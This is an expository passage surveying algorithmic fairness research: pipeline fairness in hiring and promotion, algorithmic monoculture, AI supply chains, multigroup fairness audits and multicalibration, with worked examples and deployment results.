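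The following example is realistic and does not require a favourite. A company promotes about one person per team and gives the most qualified member the best chance. The difference between any two teammates' chances of promotion is roughly no larger than the difference between their qualifications, which are shown in brackets.

| Stronger team | Chance of promotion | Weaker team | Chance of promotion |
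|---|---|---|---|
| Alice (0.8) | 35% | Frank (0.8) | 57% |
| Eve (0.8) | 35% | George (0.6) | 36% |
| Bob (0.7) | 25% | Julia (0.3) | 7% |
| Charlie (0.5) | 5% | Ivan (0.2) | 0% |
| Dan (0.2) | 0% | Harriet (0.1) | 0% |

Frank is no better than Alice but has a much better chance of promotion, and George overtakes Bob, who is more qualified. If a company hires talented minority candidates together so they can support each other, and spreads talented majority candidates across the other teams, the minority candidates will mostly be in Alice's position. Separating them helps with promotion, but it hurts them if the company later bases bonuses on a team's average performance.

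Auditing each stage separately misses all of this. An auditor of hiring finds that similar people have similar chances of getting onto a team, and an auditor of promotion finds that the company compares each team's members fairly with one another, but neither auditor compares Alice with Frank. Checking that teams have similar average quality does not help either, because a hostile company can still pair almost every minority member with a slightly stronger majority colleague.

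An audit of the whole pipeline could find the problem but would have to be repeated whenever the company changed its promotion policy. Dwork and colleagues instead design the hiring stage to be safe for a family of later scoring rules. The designers of the two stages need to agree only on limits to how much a person's score may depend on the rest of the team.

An *unconditional* guarantee compares everyone's scores and gives people who were not hired a score of 0. A *conditional* guarantee compares people's scores given that they are hired. Suppose two candidates are 0.1 apart, so their chances of promotion may differ by at most 10 percentage points. Each has a 10% chance of being hired, and they never join the same team. If hired, one is certain to be promoted and the other is certain not to be. Their overall chances of promotion are 10% and 0%, which meets the unconditional guarantee, but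 their chances once hired differ by 100 points, which violates the conditional one. The unconditional guarantee may be enough when interviews immediately follow a CV screening. When promotion comes years after hiring, the conditional guarantee is closer to what employees would call fair.

For the conditional guarantee, Dwork and colleagues propose the Conditioning Mechanism, which chooses a team of k people as follows.

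1. Give each candidate a weight between 0 and 1, with similar weights for similar people.
2. For each candidate, flip a biased coin that comes up heads with probability equal to the weight, and put everyone who gets heads into a pool.
3. If the pool has at least k people, draw k of them uniformly at random. If it has fewer, empty it and flip all the coins again.

The mechanism works with scoring rules that have a property called individual interchangeability. If an outsider replaces a team member, the newcomer's score may differ from the score the departing member would have received by at most the distance between the two people. Scores must also be individually fair within each team. A rule that meets both conditions may still treat unrelated teams very differently. The promotion rule in the table would give Frank a 35% chance of promotion if he took Alice's place, so it treats the two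 as interchangeable. Because the coins are independent, two similar people who are hired are almost equally likely to get any given set of colleagues, so Frank cannot systematically end up on weaker teams than Alice.

The proof requires the weights to add up to at least 1.5k. For teams of 12 or more, it also requires any two people's weights to differ by no more than the distance between them divided by 1.6. The mechanism then needs at most 1.6 attempts on average. The proven conditional bound is loose because it allows the distance between two people's distributions of scores to reach 24 times their own distance, which makes it vacuous for two people more than about 0.04 apart.

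The mechanism also cannot ensure that a team has a particular structure, such as three engineers and a designer. Dwork and colleagues offer another method for structured teams, but it works only with scoring rules that depend on how many people of each quality level a team contains. For some scoring rules, no fair hiring stage exists. For example, suppose three identical people, a, b and c, are hired in pairs, and the pair a and b scores 0, a and c scores 1, and b and c scores 0.5. Fair hiring must choose each pair equally often, so when hired, a scores 0.5 on average, b scores 0.25 and c scores 0.75.

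### When many firms use one tool

The calculation for the two colleges assumed that they decide independently. If they buy the same software and always agree, the students' chances of getting into at least one are 0.2 and 0.1. The gap stays at 0.1, so individual fairness is satisfied. But the stronger student's risk of being rejected by both rises from 64% to 80%, and the weaker student's from 81% to 90%.

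In 2021, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan studied *algorithmic monoculture*, in which many decision-makers use the same algorithm. According to *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), they found that this can reduce welfare even if the algorithm is better than any alternative each decision-maker has. This can happen because the decision-makers' errors are correlated, so a candidate whom the algorithm underrates is underrated by every firm that uses it.

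Later theoretical papers disagree on how much this matters. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a tight bound on the welfare lost in one model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture there seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare. It leaves open whether the same is true in other models, and overall welfare can stay high even when the same few people lose every time. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) finds that informational considerations favour using a variety of algorithms over a single one, provided the single one is no better than each of the others.

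The best evidence from real use comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which draws on about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers. All of them screened candidates through one vendor, pymetrics, which scores people on how they play online games. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, more than if the decisions had been independent. In a simulation where people applied more widely, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

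Ten careful employers working separately would tend to turn down the same weak candidate, so correlated rejection does not prove error. Bommasani and colleagues compare their data with an experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms, where rejections looked independent. But the experimenters had made those applications about equally appealing, which removes much of the usual reason for employers to agree. A stronger point is that each of 939 sampled applicants would have received a recommendation from at least 52 of 495 models.

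In the same data, combining many decisions hides a group disparity. Across all positions, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The ratio of these rates is 0.90, above the 0.8 threshold below which American regulators look for discrimination. When each position is considered separately, the ratio for Black applicants fell below 0.8 by a statistically significant margin in about 11% of positions, and those positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications.

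### Supply chains

Firms increasingly share parts of a model as well as finished tools. A company may adapt one developer's general-purpose model with another's data and sell the result to a bank. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) represents such arrangements as a graph with arrows from each model or dataset to whatever is built from it. The paper shows, with theory and experiments, that a fairness constraint on the original model changes the trade-off between accuracy and fairness available to those who adapt it, even when they use a different definition of fairness. The bank may therefore be unable to reach a balance that another base model would have allowed, and it may not know that the base model is the cause.

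*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) adds that datasets introduced at different points may overlap, which could disrupt calibration for some groups in the finished product, but it does not measure how often this happens. Hopkins and colleagues likewise present case studies and do not audit a commercial chain from base model to final decision. Even the pymetrics data stop at the recommendation. They do not show whom the employers hired, which colleagues those people joined or who was later promoted, so they cannot be used to determine whether the unfairness that Dwork and colleagues constructed in theory occurs in real companies.

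## Multigroup fairness: one guarantee for many overlapping groups

Suppose a program accepts every Black man and every white woman who applies, and rejects everyone else. If the four combinations of race and sex are equally common among applicants, it accepts half of the men, half of the women, half of the Black applicants and half of the white applicants. It therefore satisfies statistical parity by race and by sex, even though it rejects every Black woman and every white man. The example comes from *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018), which also reports that standard learning methods treat subgroups unfairly in similar ways on real data.

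Checking the four combinations would expose this program, but another program could discriminate by age or disability within those combinations. Checking every combination soon becomes impractical, since eighteen yes/no attributes already give 262,144 profiles. Only a perfect classifier could be fair to every conceivable group, because the people a classifier gets wrong are themselves a group that it treats badly.

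*Multigroup fairness* requires a group fairness criterion to hold for every group in a large collection fixed in advance, such as all groups that can be defined by a few attributes or a small decision tree. The groups may overlap. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*, describe it as a bridge between group fairness and individual fairness.

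### Auditing many groups

Kearns and colleagues measure a violation of statistical parity by multiplying a group's share of the population by the gap between its acceptance rate and the overall rate. For Black women in the example, this is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The weighting protects small groups less, because a sample contains too few of their members to establish a gap. With d yes/no attributes, a sample of roughly d/ε² people is enough to estimate the violations for all 2^d profiles to within ε, but searching through that many profiles takes a long time.

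Kearns and colleagues prove that this search is equivalent to *weak agnostic learning*. A weak agnostic learner must find a rule that is more accurate than a coin toss by some margin whenever a rule in its class is more accurate by a larger margin. The two problems are linked because membership in a mistreated group helps to predict the program's decisions. In the example, someone who guesses "reject" for Black women and "accept" for everyone else is right 75% of the time. Conversely, if membership in a group predicts the decisions better than chance, either the group or its complement has an unusual acceptance rate. The same holds for false positive rates if the auditor looks only at people without the outcome.

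Weak agnostic learning is hard in the worst case. Kearns and colleagues conclude that, under standard but unspecified intractability assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can always audit even simple collections, such as groups defined by conjunctions ("Black and female and over 40"). For conjunctions, a 2009 theorem by Vitaly Feldman and colleagues shows that it is enough to assume NP-hard problems have no efficient algorithm. Whether that is true is the open P versus NP problem.

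The equivalence is more encouraging in practice, because ordinary learning software often succeeds on problems that are hard in the worst case. Kearns and colleagues used linear regression as an auditor on a dataset about communities and crime, and trained classifiers with approximately equal false positive rates across every group that a weighted sum of 18 protected attributes could define. If such an audit finds no violation, that proves little, since the software may have missed a group that another method would find.

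### Multicalibration and its algorithm

Kearns and colleagues extended parity and error rates to many groups. Independently, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) did the same for calibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. A predictor is *multicalibrated* on a collection of groups if, for every group S and every score v, the members of S with score v have the outcome at a rate within α of v. This condition may fail for up to a fraction α of each group, because some scores may belong to very few people. Multicalibration inspired metric multifairness, a later criterion for sets of pairs.

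The algorithm repeatedly corrects a predictor:

1. Start with any predictor, for example one that gives everyone 0.5.
2. Search for a group and a score level at which the average outcome differs from the score by more than the tolerance.
3. If there is one, shift those people's scores by the difference, keeping them between 0 and 1, and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Suppose 5% of the population belong to some group and have a score of 0.3, but half of them have the outcome. The algorithm raises their scores to 0.5. For people who share a score, the mean squared error is the variance of their outcomes plus the squared difference between the score and their average outcome. The correction removes the second term, which is 0.2² = 0.04, so the error over the whole population falls by 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002.

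If everyone's score starts at 0.5, the mean squared distance between scores and true probabilities is at most 0.25, so the algorithm can make at most 125 corrections of that size. Correcting one group's scores may worsen another group's calibration, but the algorithm cannot loop forever because every correction lowers the total error. If each group contains at least a fraction γ of the population, the number of corrections grows no faster than 1/(α⁴γ), regardless of how many groups there are.

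In the lending example, the bank gave everyone in group 2 a score of 0.2. Suppose it scores group 1 correctly and the collection contains only "group 1", "group 2" and "steady income". The only people with a steady income who score 0.2 are the 400 in group 2. Of these, 70% would repay, so the algorithm raises their scores to 0.7. The remaining 1,000 members of group 2 still score 0.2 but never repay, so the algorithm lowers their scores to 0. It makes these corrections without the bank having to list "group 2 with a steady income" as a group.

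For the same reason, multicalibration need not make predictions less accurate. A lender can start from its existing model, and each correction brings the scores closer to the truth. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a multicalibrated predictor exists whose mean squared error is at most 6α above that of the best model in any given set. They also had to address overfitting, because each correction changes the score levels that the algorithm tests next on the same data. To do this, they use techniques from differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the answers.

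The search again takes the most computation. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that learning a multicalibrated predictor is equivalent to weak agnostic learning over the collection. They add that, under cryptographic assumptions, the running time must grow at least as fast as some fixed power of the number of groups. This bound requires the strong assumption that, when each group corresponds to a secret key, some functions take time exponential in the key's length to break. The weaker claim that no polynomial-time method works for every collection requires only functions that no polynomial-time method can break.

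### The reply to the impossibility theorem

Since calibration and balance conflict when base rates differ, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues strengthen calibration and do not enforce balance. They argue that even the true probabilities usually violate balance. Suppose a forecaster predicts the weather for ten winter days a year ahead, giving each day a 0.8 chance of rain in city A and 0.2 in city B. It rains on eight of the days in A and two in B. The forecast is perfectly calibrated, but the dry days have an average score of 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B. The mayor of A could complain that her city's dry days were just as dry as B's. The forecaster can answer that nobody could have known in advance which days would be dry.

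A defender of equal error rates can accept all this and still object. A high forecast chance of rain does no harm to a day that stays dry, but a high risk score may put a defendant who would not have been re-arrested in jail for months. If nobody can identify such defendants in advance, someone will be harmed by that ignorance, and balance concerns how the harm falls on different groups. The ignorance is also partly a choice, because a court or bank can often collect better information, while a forecaster can do little to improve a prediction of the weather a year away. Finally, base rates may reflect past injustice, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that someone may enforce balance for this reason, as "corrective discrimination".

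They answer with the example of Tay-Sachs disease, which is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. Lowering Ashkenazi patients' risk scores to equalise error rates would be absurd. Multicalibration instead requires the company to predict accurately within both populations. The argument is good in diagnosis, where an accurate score helps the patient, but weaker in bail decisions, where a high score is used against the defendant. Multicalibration also doesn't reduce the original disparity. The bank's scores of 0.7 and 0 are multicalibrated on both groups and both income levels, but they are still unbalanced for defaulters.

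### Unjust or mismeasured outcomes

A more basic objection, which also applies to calibration, is that multicalibration matches scores to outcomes that may themselves be unjust. If policing is biased, a multicalibrated score for re-arrest reproduces that bias in every subgroup. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues concede that unfair data is the most important problem their definition does not address. They add that records may lack the attributes needed to identify a group's qualified members, just as the employer's data in the advertising example did not show who was a new mother.

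Dwork, Reingold and Rothblum replied in *From the Real Towards the Ideal* (2023). They point out that success depends on both the person and their surroundings, which disadvantage some groups. They start with a transformation that turns each person's probability of success in the real world into a probability in a better one. The aim is a predictor that a chosen family of tests cannot distinguish from the transformed probabilities. The paper characterises exactly which transformations allow such a predictor to be learned from real outcomes alone.

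Adding 0.1 to everyone's probability in a disadvantaged group is easy because the group's average also rises by 0.1, but doubling everyone's odds can be impossible because the new average depends on how probabilities vary within the group. Suppose the group's average is 0.5. If everyone has a 0.5 chance, doubling the odds would raise the average to 0.67. If half the people have a 0.9 chance and half have a 0.1 chance, it would raise the average to 0.56. When no available attribute separates the two kinds of people, one outcome per person is not enough to tell which case holds.

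The reply shows that a predictor need not reproduce existing injustice, but the transformation has to come from outside the data. Someone must decide how much a group's surroundings have held it back, just as someone must supply the metric for individual fairness.

Statistics can do more when the problem is poor measurement. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) corrects predictors without using clean outcome labels. In tests on four tabular datasets with six kinds of model, the correction was especially useful for predictors trained on imperfect labels, because they were less calibrated beforehand. The researchers checked the results against clean labels, but a court could not do the same because it has no clean record of who reoffended.

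### Indistinguishable outcomes and many losses

An applicant repays a loan or defaults on it only once, so no record can confirm that the chance was 0.7. In the Simons Foundation lecture *Fairness, Randomness, and the Crystal Ball*, Dwork asked what the probability of a non-repeatable event is. *Outcome indistinguishability* replaces this question with one that can be tested on data. A coin weighted by each person's score produces a simulated outcome, and the predictor passes if no test in a chosen family can tell the simulated outcomes from the real ones. Gopalan, Kim and colleagues (2022) note in *Low-Degree Multicalibration* that this condition is equivalent to multicalibration. With funding from the collaboration, Casacuberta and colleagues used multicalibration to strengthen several classical theorems in complexity theory.

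*Omniprediction* means learning one predictor for many uses, without knowing in advance how its users will weigh errors. If a user's loss function is convex and does not change too abruptly, a multicalibrated predictor lets that user do about as well as the best rule in the class for that loss.

### The price in data

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that achieving a multicalibration error of ε requires about 1/ε³ examples, compared with about 1/ε² for ordinary calibration. At ε = 0.05, this means 8,000 examples instead of 400, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) shows that estimating a given predictor's multicalibration error can take more computation than learning a multicalibrated predictor, so an outside auditor may need more computation than the firm that builds the model.

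A similar gap appears when a predictor must issue scores one at a time and outcomes may follow any pattern. According to *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026), total multicalibration error over T rounds must grow at least as fast as T^(2/3), even with three non-overlapping groups, if membership may depend on the score. Error for ordinary calibration can grow more slowly. Over a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000, or 0.01 per prediction, so the bound does not make multicalibration impractical.

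When the task is to predict one of many categories, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of categories. Gopalan and colleagues, partly funded by the collaboration, reduced this to polynomial growth by weakening the definition. One level above multi-accuracy, their definition also requires the errors, weighted by the score, to average to zero within each group. This prevents overconfident predictions within a group, which multi-accuracy allows. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (2025), also partly funded by the collaboration, studies another less demanding option, which combines multi-accuracy with ordinary calibration over the whole population.

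### Tests and deployments

An early application came in 2020, when the Israeli health organisation Clalit wanted to identify patients at high risk from COVID-19 before it had enough cases to train a model. Noam Barda and colleagues started with a model of severe respiratory infection and used multicalibration to adjust it to published COVID-19 death rates. When they later tested the model on Israeli patients, the 15% it classified as high-risk included 88% of those who died. The method had produced a useful model from group averages, but this test did not measure fairness across many subgroups.

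It is less clear whether multicalibration improves on ordinary training. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (2024), Hansen, Devic and colleagues ran the first comprehensive comparison, with 40,000 experiments on eight datasets and ten models, from decision trees to language models with 90 million parameters. Models that were calibrated overall tended to be fairly well multicalibrated without any correction. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) notes that on some tasks an ordinary calibration method, such as isotonic regression, did better than a separate multicalibration step. A separate step also has a less obvious drawback, because the data set aside for it cannot be used to train the model.

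The 2017 algorithm repeatedly rounds scores into a limited set of levels, a weakness that later methods are designed to avoid. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) fits decision trees instead. In *MCGrad*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) also remove the need to define groups. The user lists features such as age and country, and the program fits trees to those features and the current score. It repeats this with the new scores and stops when the error on held-out data begins to rise.

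Tax and colleagues tested these methods on 11 public datasets, starting each time from a logistic regression. They measured multicalibration error on a very large set of automatically generated groups and on a set of fewer than 15 groups.

| Method | Average reduction in error, generated groups | Average reduction in error, listed groups |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56.1% | 54% |
| Discretization-free method | 11.9% | 51% |
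| Isotonic regression | 9.6% | 16% |
| 2017 algorithm | 1.4% | 36% |

The 2017 algorithm and the discretization-free method were given only the short list of groups, so they were at a disadvantage on the generated groups. On the listed groups, MCGrad's lead over the discretization-free method is small. The 2017 algorithm increased the error on the generated groups in four of the datasets, and this poor result fits what Hansen and colleagues found.

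Meta, where most of the MCGrad team works, has used the program on hundreds of models. It significantly outperformed Platt scaling, a standard calibration method, on 24 of the 27 models tested live. In offline tests on another 120 models, overall calibration improved for 86%, and the median calibration error fell by 54%. The gains in accuracy were mostly modest, with a median reduction in log loss of 1.4%. About a tenth of the models became noticeably less calibrated, which Tax and colleagues attribute mostly to engineers' mistakes in specifying the data. These results show that multicalibration can be commercially worthwhile, but they cover overall performance and do not measure how much any demographic group gained.

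### Predicting a model's own errors

A predictor's scores also imply an estimate of its error. If a score of p is right, the expected squared error is p(1 − p), which is 0.16 for a score of 0.2. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) proves that another model can improve on this estimate only if the predictor violates multicalibration, and that the other model's estimates show where the violation occurs.

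For example, the bank gives everyone in group 2 a score of 0.2. The expected squared error is 0.46 for people with a steady income and 0.04 for the others. The average over the group is exactly 0.16, which matches the bank's estimate, so the estimate looks correct until someone predicts the error from income. In general, the violation is at least half of the other model's improvement in mean squared error.

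Auditors can therefore test a model simply by training any standard regression program to predict the model's errors and checking whether it beats the model's own estimate. Gollakota and colleagues tried this with six kinds of predictor on two datasets, about credit defaults and bank marketing. The improvement was larger for predictors with higher multicalibration error. There was almost no improvement for logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, which were already well calibrated. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) applies the same equivalence to classifiers that may decline to answer.

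The method cannot detect miscalibration at a score of 0.5, because the squared error there is 0.25 whether or not the outcome occurs. If a predictor gives everyone 0.5, its error is therefore known exactly, however badly calibrated it is. Auditors can address this by using several measures of error that fail at different scores. They may also have information that the developer lacked. For example, a hospital can use doctors' notes and patient histories to find failures in an X-ray model that is multicalibrated on all the information its developer had.
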